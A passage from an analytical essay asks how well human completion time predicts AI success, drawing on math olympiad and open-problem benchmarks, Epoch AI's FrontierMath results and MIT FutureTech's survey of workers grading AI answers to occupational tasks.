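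The NVIDIA system also had failures of the kind that the exponent *b* leaves out. It found its four complete proofs within 76 minutes, then searched until the deadline without improving its submissions for problems 3 and 6. The researchers let it continue after the contest. After more than eight hours in total, it produced a proof of problem 6 that independent mathematicians gave four points out of seven, but it did not improve on problem 3. More searching helped little on the problems that people found hardest, which is closer to what Gowers proposed than the token use on Project Euler is.

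### Larger sets of contest problems

Larger collections show a weaker link. *RIDE* (2025), a method for making mathematics questions harder for AI, compared models' average accuracy on contest problems against the problems' difficulty ratings from Art of Problem Solving, an online community for contest mathematics. The rank correlation was −0.52, where −1 would mean the two orders of difficulty matched exactly. Accuracy falls as human difficulty rises, but many problems are out of order. Errors in the ratings would weaken the correlation, so the true link may be somewhat stronger. The ratings are people's judgements of difficulty, not solve times.

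*Putnam-like dataset summary* (2025) tested models on problems in the style of the Putnam, a contest for American and Canadian undergraduates, arranged in six levels of difficulty. Levels 5 and 6 were much harder for the models than the rest, but level 4 was easier than level 3. The paper suggests that models may do well on problems that need long calculations or recall of known results, which people rate as harder. It also reports the same anomaly in real Putnam results. If people also do better on level 4 than on level 3, the labels are wrong and the models' results match human performance.

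Researchers could run a test that uses every problem from many contests. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *MathArena* page, answers by 104 test-takers to 1,734 contest questions are public. These contests lack a recorded human time for each problem, so researchers would have to use human success rates or estimated times instead.

The strongest AI systems of 2026 fail too few contest problems for such a test. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) describes an agent program with which GPT-5.6 and the open model Kimi K3 each solved all six IMO problems of 2026. They also got full marks on that year's physics and informatics olympiads. Because neither system failed any of the IMO problems, there is no success curve to fit to those results, and human time could predict their failures only on harder mathematics.

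## Research mathematics, where solve time is unknown

Most mathematics harder than olympiad problems is research. Mathematicians rarely record how many hours a research problem took them, and an unsolved problem has no completion time.

### Litt's objection to solve time

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, argued in an early 2026 interview with Epoch AI that solve time is a poor way to think about difficulty. Olympiad rules allow about an hour and a half per problem, which shows only that the best students can finish in that time. Litt expects professional mathematicians to take longer than those students on many olympiad problems, because they would experiment more and feel less pressure. Contest problems also draw on a small set of techniques, whereas a researcher may try anything, without knowing whether any known technique will work.

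The time a person needs to solve a problem depends partly on what they know in advance. A student who knows that a problem has a short solution using only school mathematics can ignore most approaches. A researcher who meets the same problem without that hint may need far longer to find the same proof. AI models tested on contest papers also get this hint.

Litt thinks the best way to judge a problem's difficulty may be to look at the proof once someone has found it. He sees a danger in doing this with AI, because people can always decide afterwards that the problem was easy. Difficulty judged this way also can't be used to predict whether AI will find a proof.

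In the same interview, however, Litt said that models could not do any task that takes a person six months, and that this was the biggest obstacle to automating mathematical research, as it was elsewhere. When the interviewers pointed out that he had also said models lack good ideas, Litt agreed that the two remarks were in tension. He said that a new technique may amount to putting a hundred known things together, which requires time and perhaps other things too. He first encountered one of his own problems in 2016 and solved it in 2024, after keeping it in the back of his mind for years.

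### Unsolved problems as lower bounds

METR's correction for failed attempts divides by the share of people who succeed. For an unsolved problem that share is zero, so the correction gives no finite time. The failed attempts still provide a lower bound. Suppose mathematicians have the same small chance of solving a problem in every hour they work on it, and would need *m* hours on average. The chance that *T* hours of work produce no solution is

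P(no solution) = exp(−T/m)

If a problem takes *m* hours of work to solve on average, and each hour has the same chance of success, the chance of failing for *T* hours is e^(−*T*/*m*). This chance is below 5% when *m* is less than *T*/3. Failure over *T* hours therefore suggests, at about 95% confidence, that the average time is at least *T*/3. For example, if ten mathematicians each spent a month on a problem and failed, the problem probably takes at least three months of work on average. If nobody has seriously tried it, there is no lower bound.

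The bound depends on hours worked, which may have little to do with how long a problem has been open. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, stood for nearly 170 years, but according to Scientific American most serious mathematicians would never attempt it. Litt believes nearly all research problems get too little attention, because often only about ten people understand the statement.

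The assumption of a constant chance of success per hour can also fail. Litt's 2024 solution needed a result that did not exist until 2023, so the hours he spent before then could not have led to that proof. The time a person needs to solve a problem can fall sharply when someone else publishes a missing result.

When AI solves an open problem, how long a human would have needed remains unknown. The computer scientist Donald Knuth had worked for several weeks on a problem about splitting a three-dimensional network into three closed paths. According to Engineer's Codex's *Claude Just Solved an Open Math Problem That Had Stumped Researchers*, Claude Opus 4.6 solved it in about an hour. Knuth's several weeks are therefore only a lower bound on the time he would have needed. Timothy Gowers twice had a similar experience. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians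 have mixed feelings* reports that GPT-5.6 Pro solved, on its first attempt, problems on which he had already spent considerable time.

### How mathematicians estimate the missing times

In early 2026, Epoch AI released a pilot benchmark of 14 unsolved mathematics problems. A computer program can check any proposed solution. Because the solve times are unknown, Epoch AI asked mathematicians to estimate them. According to its *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, each contributor estimated how long the mathematician most capable of solving the problem would need, working full time, to have a 50% chance of success. The estimates ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years. Contributors also estimated how many people had made serious attempts, with answers ranging from 2–4 to 50–100.

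These estimates are for the best person in the world for the problem, whereas METR's baseliners were qualified professionals new to the project. A typical mathematician might therefore need many times longer or never succeed. Epoch AI's contributors also stressed that their guesses were quite possibly no better than noise. Epoch AI thinks the wide range still carries some information. The middle of the longest estimate is about 140 times the middle of the shortest, so even guesses that are wrong by a factor of five could distinguish the shortest problems from the longest.

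Contributors also rated how notable a solution would be. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* defines four tiers. A "moderately interesting" problem must be at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams must have worked on it. A "solid result" would please a strong researcher in the area, a "major advance" would attract notice across a broad field such as number theory, and a "breakthrough" would interest most mathematicians. Notability differs from difficulty, but Litt notes that the two are correlated because people try the interesting problems, and those that remain unsolved tend to be hard.

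A problem may also have no solution of the required kind, because the object sought does not exist or is too large for the program to check. Epoch AI estimates that this applies to at least 10% of the problems, and probably fewer than 40%. An AI's failure on such a problem is not evidence about its ability, and the human completion time is infinite.

### The estimates against the results

The first problem AI solved in the benchmark concerns hypergraphs, networks whose links can join more than two points. The task was to build larger hypergraphs that avoid a certain pattern than anyone had built before. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* traces the problem to a 2019 paper by Will Brian and Paul Larson, who failed to solve it then and in several later attempts. In Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs*, Brian estimated that an expert would need one to three months to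 solve it and that five to ten mathematicians had seriously tried.

GPT-5.4 Pro, prompted by two outside users, was the first to solve the problem. Epoch AI then gave six other models four attempts each. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved it twice, Claude Opus 4.6 solved it once, and GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 never did. Based on its Project Euler curve, GPT-5.4 would have had about a 1% chance of solving a problem that takes a person a working month.

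The mismatch has several possible explanations. The Project Euler curve is based on problems that take the fastest solvers minutes or hours, so extending it to a month is a guess. Brian's estimate may also have been too long. He had already wondered whether the AI's approach might work, but it had seemed hard to work out, so part of the difficulty for humans may have been the effort of trying it. Epoch AI had about 15 problems, and the first solved was likely to be one whose difficulty the contributor had overestimated. In July 2026 Epoch AI removed the problem from the benchmark after deciding that it had not been notable enough.

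A harder problem asked for a polynomial of degree 23 whose roots have a particular pattern of symmetries, known as the Mathieu group M23. Epoch AI's *Inverse Galois* gives the contributor's time estimate as three to 12 months and rates a solution as a major advance. Litt had said that the problem would certainly be solved if the United States spent a large part of its mathematics budget on it. In August 2026 a team working with AI solved it. Epoch AI first credited the solution to humans, because a team member said it would be practically impossible to separate the human reasoning from the AI's. The problem with the longer estimate was therefore solved later and with more human help, as expected from the estimates. But this compares only two problems, and contributors reported the same number of serious attempts for both.

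Problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős provide a larger test, though without time estimates. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (September 2026) introduced 68 of them, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom had chosen as significant and difficult. Models had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. With one attempt and $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two, and four other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

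Epoch AI also gave Astra extra attempts, often with larger budgets. Astra solved five problems at least once. It solved two of these on every attempt (six of six and four of four), while all 172 attempts on problems outside these five failed. METR's software tasks show the same all-or-nothing pattern. The result depends largely on something about each problem that a shared lower bound on human time would not reveal.

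Human judgement of difficulty seems to have been a rough guide to difficulty for AI here. Semafor's *AI solves tens of unsolved math problems* (2026) reported in February that AI tools had helped to solve around 100 Erdős problems, yet Bloom estimated that AI had by August solved only three to five of the calibre of his 68. But the low score overstates the difficulty for AI, because Bloom could choose only problems that were still open, which excluded any that AI had already solved, and because the models had to formalise their proofs. An earlier AI disproof of an Erdős conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

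### Results since September 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published an unreleased model's results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000, so the model produced results on about 9%. OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27%. By 10 October it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. About 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

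Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, cite the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that companies announce successes and leave out failures. OpenAI's release gives the number of problems attempted, which most AI announcements omit. But OpenAI has not said which of the 4,000 problems its model failed to solve, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). Without that list, outsiders cannot ask experts to estimate times for the solved and unsolved problems and compare them.

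A problem's importance seems to predict failure poorly. Leech and colleagues note that the results include 90 of the 500 open problems that AI models rank as the most important in mathematics. Even if OpenAI posed all 500, the success rate would be 18%, twice the overall rate. AI rankings are weak evidence of difficulty for people, and some of the 90 may be special cases.

In September OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid motion, after its model had worked on it for 88 hours. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge, which found that the Lean proof does not match the accompanying paper. Hansen nevertheless thinks the Lean code contains a real solution. In his interview early in the year, Litt had predicted that AI would solve no Millennium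 problem on its own within ten years.

On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof about another Millennium problem, the existence of Yang–Mills theory, but it has withheld the 1,147-page text. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. If these proofs hold up, AI can solve some problems that people failed to solve for generations, while it still fails on many that have received much less attention. The Erdős test used a different model and a small budget, so some of the contrast may come from computing power. Even so, Litt's claim that models fail at six-month tasks no longer holds for all of mathematics.

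### What makes a research problem hard for people

A research problem can take people a long time because they lack a piece of knowledge. Litt notes that a person who needs an intermediate result must first realise that it might exist, then prove it or find it. A model that has memorised the literature may skip that work, so a question that tests people's reasoning may mostly test a model's knowledge. In 2025, models could still fail because they lacked obscure knowledge. ChatGPT Agent, the only model with web search in one of Epoch AI's comparisons, solved 14 problems that no other model solved. Epoch AI also found that models did worse on problems rated as needing more background, but creativity ratings did not predict their scores.

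People spend time searching the literature even when the answer is already in print. Many early AI successes on Erdős problems came from finding existing solutions in what Semafor calls a "souped-up literature search". Specialists may not know that a useful result exists in another field, and Bloom says in Epoch AI's *Editorial Board Commentary* that AI has proved very capable at drawing such connections. The time people spend looking for a known result therefore predicts little about whether AI will fail, provided the model has access to the result.

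A problem can stay open for lack of attention even if it isn't hard. Models remove this obstacle almost completely, because they can try thousands of problems cheaply. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that OpenAI's October results cost an average of $100 to $1,000 each in computing. Another problem in Epoch AI's benchmark asked for a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a grid of plus and minus ones in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. In *New Hadamard matrices*, Nechita (2026) quotes Alpöge's account of finding it, along with matrices for all the other missing sizes up to 2,000, during "weekend fun" with two other people and Claude.

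People can also lose years by expecting the wrong answer. Most researchers had long believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a limit on how fast any algorithm can solve certain problems, but OpenAI claimed in October to have disproved it. A model can search for a proof and a counterexample in parallel with little extra effort. This could explain why the Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, was settled so suddenly. Fortune (2026) reports that others had verified the AI's result by the next morning. But only 21% of OpenAI's 372 results are counterexamples, so expecting the wrong answer explains a minority of recent successes.

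Of the obstacles that stop people, the need for new theory is the most likely to stop models too. Litt says a mathematician learns to work with a new kind of object by playing with it for months, while a model has to be retrained to gain comparable familiarity. He would take a new definition, an interesting conjecture or a technique without precursors as a sign that AI can develop new theory. Bloom wrote in the summer of 2026 that AI's progress up to then had come from existing techniques, often combined creatively. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture, an Erdős problem from 1946, applied deep results from number theory to combinatorics. The Decoder reports that within a week people had adapted the technique to disprove another major conjecture. It is still unclear whether the results since September contain new theory, because mathematicians may need years to understand them.

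### Time as a rough ordering

Human completion time could still sort research problems roughly, even if it fails on individual ones. FrontierMath, Epoch AI's older benchmark of problems with known answers, provides some support. Its first three tiers cover undergraduate, graduate and research-level mathematics, and Epoch AI later added Tier 4 for exceptionally difficult problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that, across the whole benchmark, a typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days.

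Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports that solve rates fall as the tiers rise. At that time, 57% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 had been solved at least once by some model. The tiers measure the level of mathematics as well as the time a problem takes, so the fall may partly reflect the knowledge each tier requires. Faulty problems are unlikely to explain the difference between Tiers 1–3 and Tier 4, because Epoch AI corrected or removed similar shares of both in June 2026 (43% and 38%).

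At a competition at MIT, Epoch AI gave eight teams of four or five strong students and experts 4.5 hours to solve 23 FrontierMath problems. That is about one person-hour per problem, too little for the harder ones. The average team solved 19% of the problems, and the teams together solved eight (35%). The model o4-mini solved five of the same 23, all of which at least one team had also solved. If the problems o4-mini solved were unrelated to the ones people solved, the chance that all five would be among those eight would be about 0.2%. The competition therefore links AI success to what people can do in a limited time, though it does not show how long each problem takes them.

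The best results on four sets from late 2026 also follow a rough order.

| Problems | What is known about human time | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Several hours to several days across FrontierMath as a whole | 97.6% |
| First Proof, third batch | People have solved them, with proofs of at most 12 pages | 9 of 10 |
| OpenAI's open problems | Lower bounds only | 372 of about 4,000, some only in part |
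| Bloom's Erdős problems | Lower bounds only, on problems chosen as difficult | 2 of 68, or 5 with extra attempts |

The Tier 4 result is for GPT-6 Astra. According to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated in September. When the tier launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. The result in the second row is from First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research problems with known solutions, and is for an agent program built on Astra. Astra alone solved seven of the ten problems.

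AI did far better on problems that people had solved than on unsolved problems. But the rows differ in the models, the computing budgets and the form of proof required. The problems in the first two rows can also be solved with existing theory, because people have already solved them. The comparison supports a coarse division between solved and unsolved problems, but it provides little evidence on whether a three-month problem is harder for AI than a one-month problem.

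Astra solves almost every Tier 4 problem, so the tier no longer gives a useful success curve. Suppose a typical Tier 4 problem takes an expert 16 hours. With the slope from METR's software tasks, a 97.6% success rate implies a horizon of about 1,260 hours, or seven and a half working months. With the median slope from Project Euler, the horizon is about 100 hours, or two and a half weeks. To choose between these figures, researchers would need problems that take experts weeks or months, with recorded solve times. First Proof's problems come closest, since the mathematicians who solved them could log their hours.

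## AI success and human time across occupations

In most paid work, unlike in research mathematics, people can say roughly how long their tasks take. Mertens and colleagues at MIT FutureTech asked thousands of American workers how long their tasks took and had them grade AI answers to the same tasks. They released preliminary results in April 2026 and a much larger set in July.

### What the workers graded

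The tasks come from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people do in each occupation. It lists 18,786 tasks, and the researchers kept the 11,768 for which GPT-4 judged that a language model would cut a worker's time by more than 10%. O*NET describes each task in a single line, so GPT-5 wrote concrete examples, called instances, of up to about 150 words. Each instance had to contain all the information needed for an answer. The July results cover 6,648 tasks and 12,078 instances.

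The answers came from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025, with five models answering each instance. The graders were workers on Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in studies. They had to live in the United States and have at least six months' experience in the occupation. Each worker first confirmed that the instance was realistic and representative of the task, then graded the five answers. Nobody told them that AI had written the answers. The median human completion time that workers reported was 2.75 hours.

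Workers graded each answer from 1 to 9 by how a manager would judge it. Grades of 1 to 3 meant the answer was not useful, and grades of 4 to 6 meant it was useful after editing. A 7 meant the answer was minimally sufficient and a manager could use it unedited. An 8 meant it matched the quality of an average worker, and a 9 meant it exceeded that quality. Mertens and colleagues count a 7 or higher as success. Of the 60,845 grades, 60% were at least 7, 49.7% were at least 8, and 27% were 9.

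One five-minute task was to write three restaurant bills by hand while the till was down, with a happy-hour discount and separate tax rates for food and alcohol. A model that failed this task charged two groups $6 each for a shared dish that cost $6 in total after the discount. A one-week task was to design a nine-month training programme for future supervisors at a firm of 1,200 people, on a $150,000 budget.

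### The curve for all occupations together

Mertens and colleagues fitted a single success curve to all models and tasks. Its slope is −0.27 in log-odds per tenfold increase in human time, so the odds of success fall by a factor of 1.08 with each doubling. When they refitted METR's software data, the slope was −1.08, a factor of 1.4 per doubling. Their curve gives a success rate of 65% for a half-hour task and 54% for a 25-hour task. With the steeper software slope, success would fall from 65% to 23% over the same range.

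The decline in AI success as human time rises is statistically clear, but human time barely predicts how a single answer will be graded. When the researchers averaged success within ten bands of human time, a straight line explained 91% of the variation between bands, but with 100 bands it explained only 37%. For individual grades, the pseudo-R² was 0.005, compared with 0.25 to 0.40 in Peters's hacking data. Adding each model's size and release period raised the survey's figure only to 0.014.

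Part of the slope exists because AI tends to do worse in occupations with longer tasks. With controls for the workers' backgrounds, the slope was −0.24. When the researchers also compared tasks only within the same occupation, it shrank to −0.17, a factor of 1.05 per doubling of human time. Within an occupation, human time matters even less than the overall curve suggests.

METR's very short tasks do not explain the difference, because dropping them changed the refitted slope only from −1.08 to −0.99. Mixing strong and weak models could flatten a curve, because each model's curve sits at a different height. Mertens and colleagues therefore fitted separate curves, but these were not systematically steeper than the combined one.

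The researchers found a small difference by model size. The odds factor is 1.10 for models with more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and 1.07 for smaller ones, because the larger models' advantage shrinks on longer tasks. Newer models have almost the same slope as older ones and succeed more often at every length. Their preferred explanation for the gap with METR is that METR's tasks, such as finding a particular bug, tend to have a definite right result, while an office worker can often do a task acceptably in many ways.

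### Crashing waves and rising tides

Mertens and colleagues call the steep pattern a "crashing wave". When a model with a steep success curve improves, it gains most on tasks near its horizon, moving quickly from nearly always failing at them to nearly always succeeding. They call the flat pattern a "rising tide", because success rises by a similar amount on tasks of every length. They argue that a rising tide gives workers and governments more time to prepare. MIT FutureTech describes the result as a reversal of earlier work in the title of *New MIT research overturns prior view about how AI capabilities could overtake*.

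The gap between the two patterns depends on the pace of improvement as well as the slope. For success on tasks of a given length to rise from 10% to 90%, the odds must grow 81-fold. In the survey, the best models' odds of success grew by a factor of about 1.5 per year, so the rise would take about 11 years. On METR's software tasks, the horizon doubles every 207 days and each doubling multiplies the odds by 1.8, so the odds grow by a factor of about 2.9 per year. At that pace the rise would take about four years, so the wave pattern is faster than the tide pattern but not sudden.

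A larger gap in the argument that workers will see change coming is that a success curve averages over many tasks, so it can rise smoothly even if AI's success on individual tasks jumps abruptly. If AI's results on office work are as all-or-nothing as its results on METR's software tasks, AI could go from failing to succeeding at each task it can't yet do within one or two model releases, while the average rises slowly. A worker whose job consists mostly of one such task could still be caught by surprise.

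The survey data cannot rule this out, because Mertens and colleagues do not report repeated answers by the same model to the same instance. A flat curve may even give an individual worker less warning than a steep one, because the length of a task is then a weak guide to whether AI will master it next. When the curve is steep, someone whose tasks take a day can watch AI master one-hour tasks and then four-hour tasks before it masters theirs.

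### Differences between job families

O*NET groups occupations into 22 job families, and Mertens and colleagues fitted a curve to each. The table converts their slopes and standard errors into odds factors per doubling of human time. A factor below 1 means AI did better on longer tasks.

| Job family | Success rate | Average human time (hours) | Odds factor per doubling (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
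| Personal care and service | 65.5% | 2.9 | 1.12 (1.05–1.20) |
| Architecture and engineering | 55.1% | 21.3 | 1.11 (1.06–1.16) |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 20.2 | 1.09 (1.05–1.13) |
| Management | 56.0% | 16.8 | 1.09 (1.05–1.13) |
| Life, physical and social science | 54.8% | 16.3 | 1.07 (1.03–1.12) |
| Community and social service | 61.5% | 11.2 | 1.07 (1.01–1.15) |
| Sales | 62.6% | 4.8 | 1.06 (1.01–1.11) |
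| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 57.4% | 14.1 | 1.06 (1.02–1.09) |
| Business and financial operations | 55.6% | 13.7 | 1.06 (1.02–1.09) |
| Protective service | 64.9% | 5.8 | 1.05 (0.97–1.12) |
| Education and library | 61.0% | 7.5 | 1.05 (1.01–1.08) |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 3.2 | 1.04 (1.00–1.09) |
| Transportation and material moving | 66.0% | 1.4 | 1.03 (0.95–1.12) |
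| Healthcare practitioners | 64.9% | 3.8 | 1.02 (0.98–1.06) |
| Construction and extraction | 68.4% | 12.1 | 1.01 (0.91–1.13) |
| Production | 67.9% | 3.3 | 1.01 (0.93–1.10) |
| Food preparation and serving | 64.8% | 2.4 | 1.00 (0.93–1.08) |
| Healthcare support | 68.0% | 1.3 | 0.99 (0.89–1.10) |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 5.1 | 0.98 (0.88–1.10) |
| Building and grounds cleaning | 66.8% | 6.6 | 0.98 (0.84–1.13) |
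| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 | 0.98 (0.87–1.10) |
| Farming, fishing and forestry | 68.0% | 4.5 | 0.94 (0.73–1.21) |

Success falls significantly with human time in 11 of the 22 families, though the result for office support is barely significant. In the other 11, the slope is not significantly different from zero. No family's interval reaches 1.28, the factor below which METR considers a horizon meaningless, so the flat overall curve does not come from mixing steep families with flat ones.

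AI success rates are generally lower in occupation families whose tasks take people longer. AI succeeded on about 55% of tasks in engineering and computing, where the average task takes more than 20 hours, and on 66–68% in transportation and healthcare support, where it takes less than an hour and a half. Construction is an exception, with a high success rate on fairly long tasks. The survey covers only the written part of construction work, so a high rate does not mean that AI can do most of a builder's job.

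Legal work has the lowest success rate. Axios' *MIT study challenges AI job apocalypse narrative* (2026), which covers the April results, attributes the low rate to the need for "precision, judgment and strategic guidance". If precision were the problem because one error spoils a legal document, longer legal tasks should fail more often. Success on legal tasks does not fall with human time in the survey data, but the data include only 600 grades for legal work, and the interval is wide enough to include the 1.08 for all occupations together.

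The estimates for small families have already changed a lot. In April, with 17,205 grades in total, only six families had a significantly negative slope. At that time, Mertens and colleagues singled out personal care as an exception to the flat pattern, with a slope that implied an odds factor of 1.3 based on 485 grades. In July, with 1,770 grades, the factor was 1.12.

### Why a horizon computed from this curve is unstable

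The survey's success curve can be converted into a time horizon, but the result is nearly meaningless. For a task of human time T, the fitted log-odds of success are

1.02 − 0.27 · log₁₀ T

The time T must be in minutes, because only then does the formula give about 60% success for the median task of 2.75 hours. Success is 50% when the log-odds are zero, so log₁₀ T is 1.02/0.27, or 3.78. The average of 41 models, some from 2023, therefore reaches 50% success at a task length of about 6,000 minutes, or 100 hours. More than 90% of the tasks in the survey are shorter than this horizon.

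Suppose the models improve slightly and the log-odds rise by 0.1 at every length. Success on a task at the horizon rises from 50% to 52.5%. The new horizon is the old one multiplied by

10^(0.1/0.27) ≈ 2.3

so it jumps from 100 hours to about 235. With METR's average slope, 0.6 per doubling, the same improvement multiplies the horizon by 2^(0.1/0.6), or 1.12.

Changing the standard for success has an even larger effect. The next table gives the horizon for each of the three quality levels, first with the survey's own slopes and then with METR's average slope. The last column changes only the slope and keeps the fitted success rate on a task of median length.

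| Standard for success | Average success rate | Horizon with the survey's slope | Horizon with METR's slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least minimally sufficient | 60.0% | 100 hours | 4.5 hours |
| At least average-worker quality | 49.7% | 2.6 hours | 2.7 hours |
| Better than an average worker | 27.0% | 0.2 seconds | 53 minutes |

The 0.2-second horizon is far outside the data and has no practical meaning. But even between the first two rows, a ten-point difference in success shortens the horizon by a factor of nearly 40.

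Small changes in procedure can also change the estimated horizon several-fold. Until February 2026, the workers saw the five answers in a fixed order, and after that in random order. The curves fitted to the two periods give almost the same success rate for the median task, 59% and 61%, but horizons of 30 hours and 165 hours. In the April version of their paper, Mertens and colleagues put the horizon of the best models of spring 2024 at three to four hours. The figures in the July version imply 20 to 30 hours for the same models, although the estimated success rate on a three-hour task rose only from about 50% to 57%.

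The same instability affects doubling times. In July the researchers estimated that the horizon of the best models doubled every 2.7 months, which they called fast compared with earlier estimates. On their curve, each doubling of human time lowers the log-odds of success by only 0.09, and newer models gain 0.41 a year, enough for more than four doublings. With METR's average slope, the same yearly gain would give a doubling time of about 17 months. So the survey's horizons appear to grow more than twice as fast as METR's original 207-day trend, even though the odds of success grew more slowly.

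Mertens and colleagues warn that if the curve of AI success against human completion time is almost flat, a slight upward shift would produce an extremely short doubling time with practically no extra automation. They therefore prefer to measure progress by how much success rates rise over time. For tasks that take people between five minutes and 24 hours, success rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year, and the failure rate halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years. These measures are also more stable. Between April and July, the estimated doubling time fell by 29%, from 3.8 to 2.7 months, while the failure-halving times fell by only about a tenth.

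The researchers' forecast also uses success rates. If progress continues at the same pace, AI would complete 88–97% of the tasks to a minimally sufficient standard by 2030, depending on how long the tasks take people. The researchers call this an upper bound because limits on computing power and slower progress in algorithms could hold models back.

### Could the survey's design have flattened the curve?

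GPT-5 had about as many words to describe a week-long task as a five-minute one, and the models had to answer both in at most 700 words. In real work, much of the time on long tasks goes to finding information, working through files and talking to other people. The instances supplied the information and left out the file work and conversations. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes some kinds of work. As a safeguard, they discarded any instance that a worker considered unrealistic or unrepresentative.

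They reply that the word limit probably mattered little because 84% of answers were under 600 words. But the models knew the limit and had instructions to be concise, so this does not show that the tasks needed no more than 600 words. They add that if the limit hurt the answers to long tasks most, it would have made the curve steeper. That is true if workers marked short answers down for leaving things out.

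Workers may instead have accepted a good outline as a good answer. Designing a nine-month training programme properly might take a person a week, but writing a 700-word plan for one takes less. The reported time would then cover the full task, while the grade would cover only the outline. The AI would need hardly more correct steps for long tasks than for short ones, which produces a flat slope in the dependent-step model that Mertens and colleagues offer as one explanation of their curve.

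Generous grading of long tasks is another possible cause. *Rising Tides*, a blog post about the April version drafted with help from AI models, suggests that graders were tired or charitable on the longer tasks. Some answers took a lot of work to check. One instance asked for a weekend staff schedule for a 150-room hotel, with at most 760 hours of labour. An answer that the researchers present as a good one gave a total of 514 hours, which is correct, but a worker had to add up 35 rows of shifts to confirm it.

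The bias would have to be large to hide a decline in success as steep as METR's. If workers graded half-hour tasks correctly, and true success then fell with task length at the rate Mertens and colleagues found in METR's data, only 23% of answers to 25-hour tasks would be acceptable. For the survey to show 54%, workers would have to accept about 40% of the unacceptable answers. That share is high, but not absurd for people who read a short answer to a long task without doing the task themselves.

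Random mistakes in grading would also flatten the curve, because they pull every success rate towards 50%. These mistakes alone could account for the difference only if workers were wrong about more than a third of the answers. Nearly every answer had only one grader, so the data do not show how often two experienced workers would disagree.

Mertens and colleagues tested for careless grading. They discarded and replaced about 43% of the data they first collected, for reasons such as failed attention checks, implausible times and contradictory answers. Among the remaining workers, the slope was almost the same for those who passed all four attention checks as for those who failed one. If inattention had flattened the curve, the slope should have been steeper for the more attentive group. But these checks do not show whether an attentive worker can spot the faults in a short answer to a week-long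 task.

The blog post also argues that workers probably guessed that AI had written the answers, since Prolific markets itself to AI developers. This could have made them stricter or more lenient, but it would change the slope only if the effect differed between short and long tasks. The post also objects that a "minimally sufficient" legal brief or engineering calculation still needs checking, which uses up the time saved. This limits what a 60% success rate means for employers, but it does not explain the flat curve, which is also flat at higher quality standards. The odds factor is 1.08 for answers of at least average quality and 1.07 for those better than an average worker's.

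The reported times are doubtful too. *Rising Tides* considers a week far too long for the training programme. It also questions the half hour reported for a task that asks how a teacher would run a half-hour video session with a student. A worker could easily have reported the length of the session instead of the time needed to plan it. Mertens and colleagues argue that errors in the times would have to be implausibly large to explain the whole gap with METR, but their calculation probably understates the effect of such errors.

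An appendix to the July paper tests whether reading the AI answers first influenced the reported times. For times reported before reading the answers, it gives a slope of −0.26, almost the same as the main result. However, the table counts all 60,845 grades as having such times, which contradicts the text, where the share is only 0.6%. If the table were right, the test would largely settle the objection that reading the answers first affected the times.

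The choice of tasks may also affect the curve. GPT-4 removed 37% of O*NET's tasks because it expected a language model to save little time on them. If these included many long tasks that AI would have failed, the curve for the remaining tasks is too flat. But many of the removed tasks were physical, with no written answer, and the 10% threshold for time saved was low, so this effect is probably modest. *Rising Tides* also points out that the prompt told GPT-4 to consider technology expected within the next 12 to 24 months, so the selection did not depend only on current ability.

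Mertens and colleagues do not claim that their results apply to all work. Mertens told MIT Sloan that many jobs include tasks that language models cannot do, so people and AI are more likely to share the work than whole occupations are to disappear.

The computer and mathematical job family helps separate the effect of the design from the effect of the field. METR's tasks come largely from the same line of work, yet their refitted odds factor is 1.4, compared with 1.09 for this family. Some of the survey's computing tasks are not programming, such as planning a training session for 25 staff on a new login system. The answer to that task was a written outline, whereas METR's suite requires working software that a program can check. If a change of task format flattens the curve this much within computing, it may also explain much of the flatness for management and legal work, which would make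 those curves weak evidence that human time fails to predict AI success when a manager or lawyer has to deliver the finished work.

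## Finished professional projects and records of AI use

The models in the MIT FutureTech survey wrote at most 700 words per answer, but a client who commissions a floor plan or a company valuation expects usable files. Three benchmarks test whether AI can deliver such finished work, and all three include human completion times. Records of how people use the AI model Claude add evidence from everyday tasks that users chose themselves.

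### Three benchmarks of finished work

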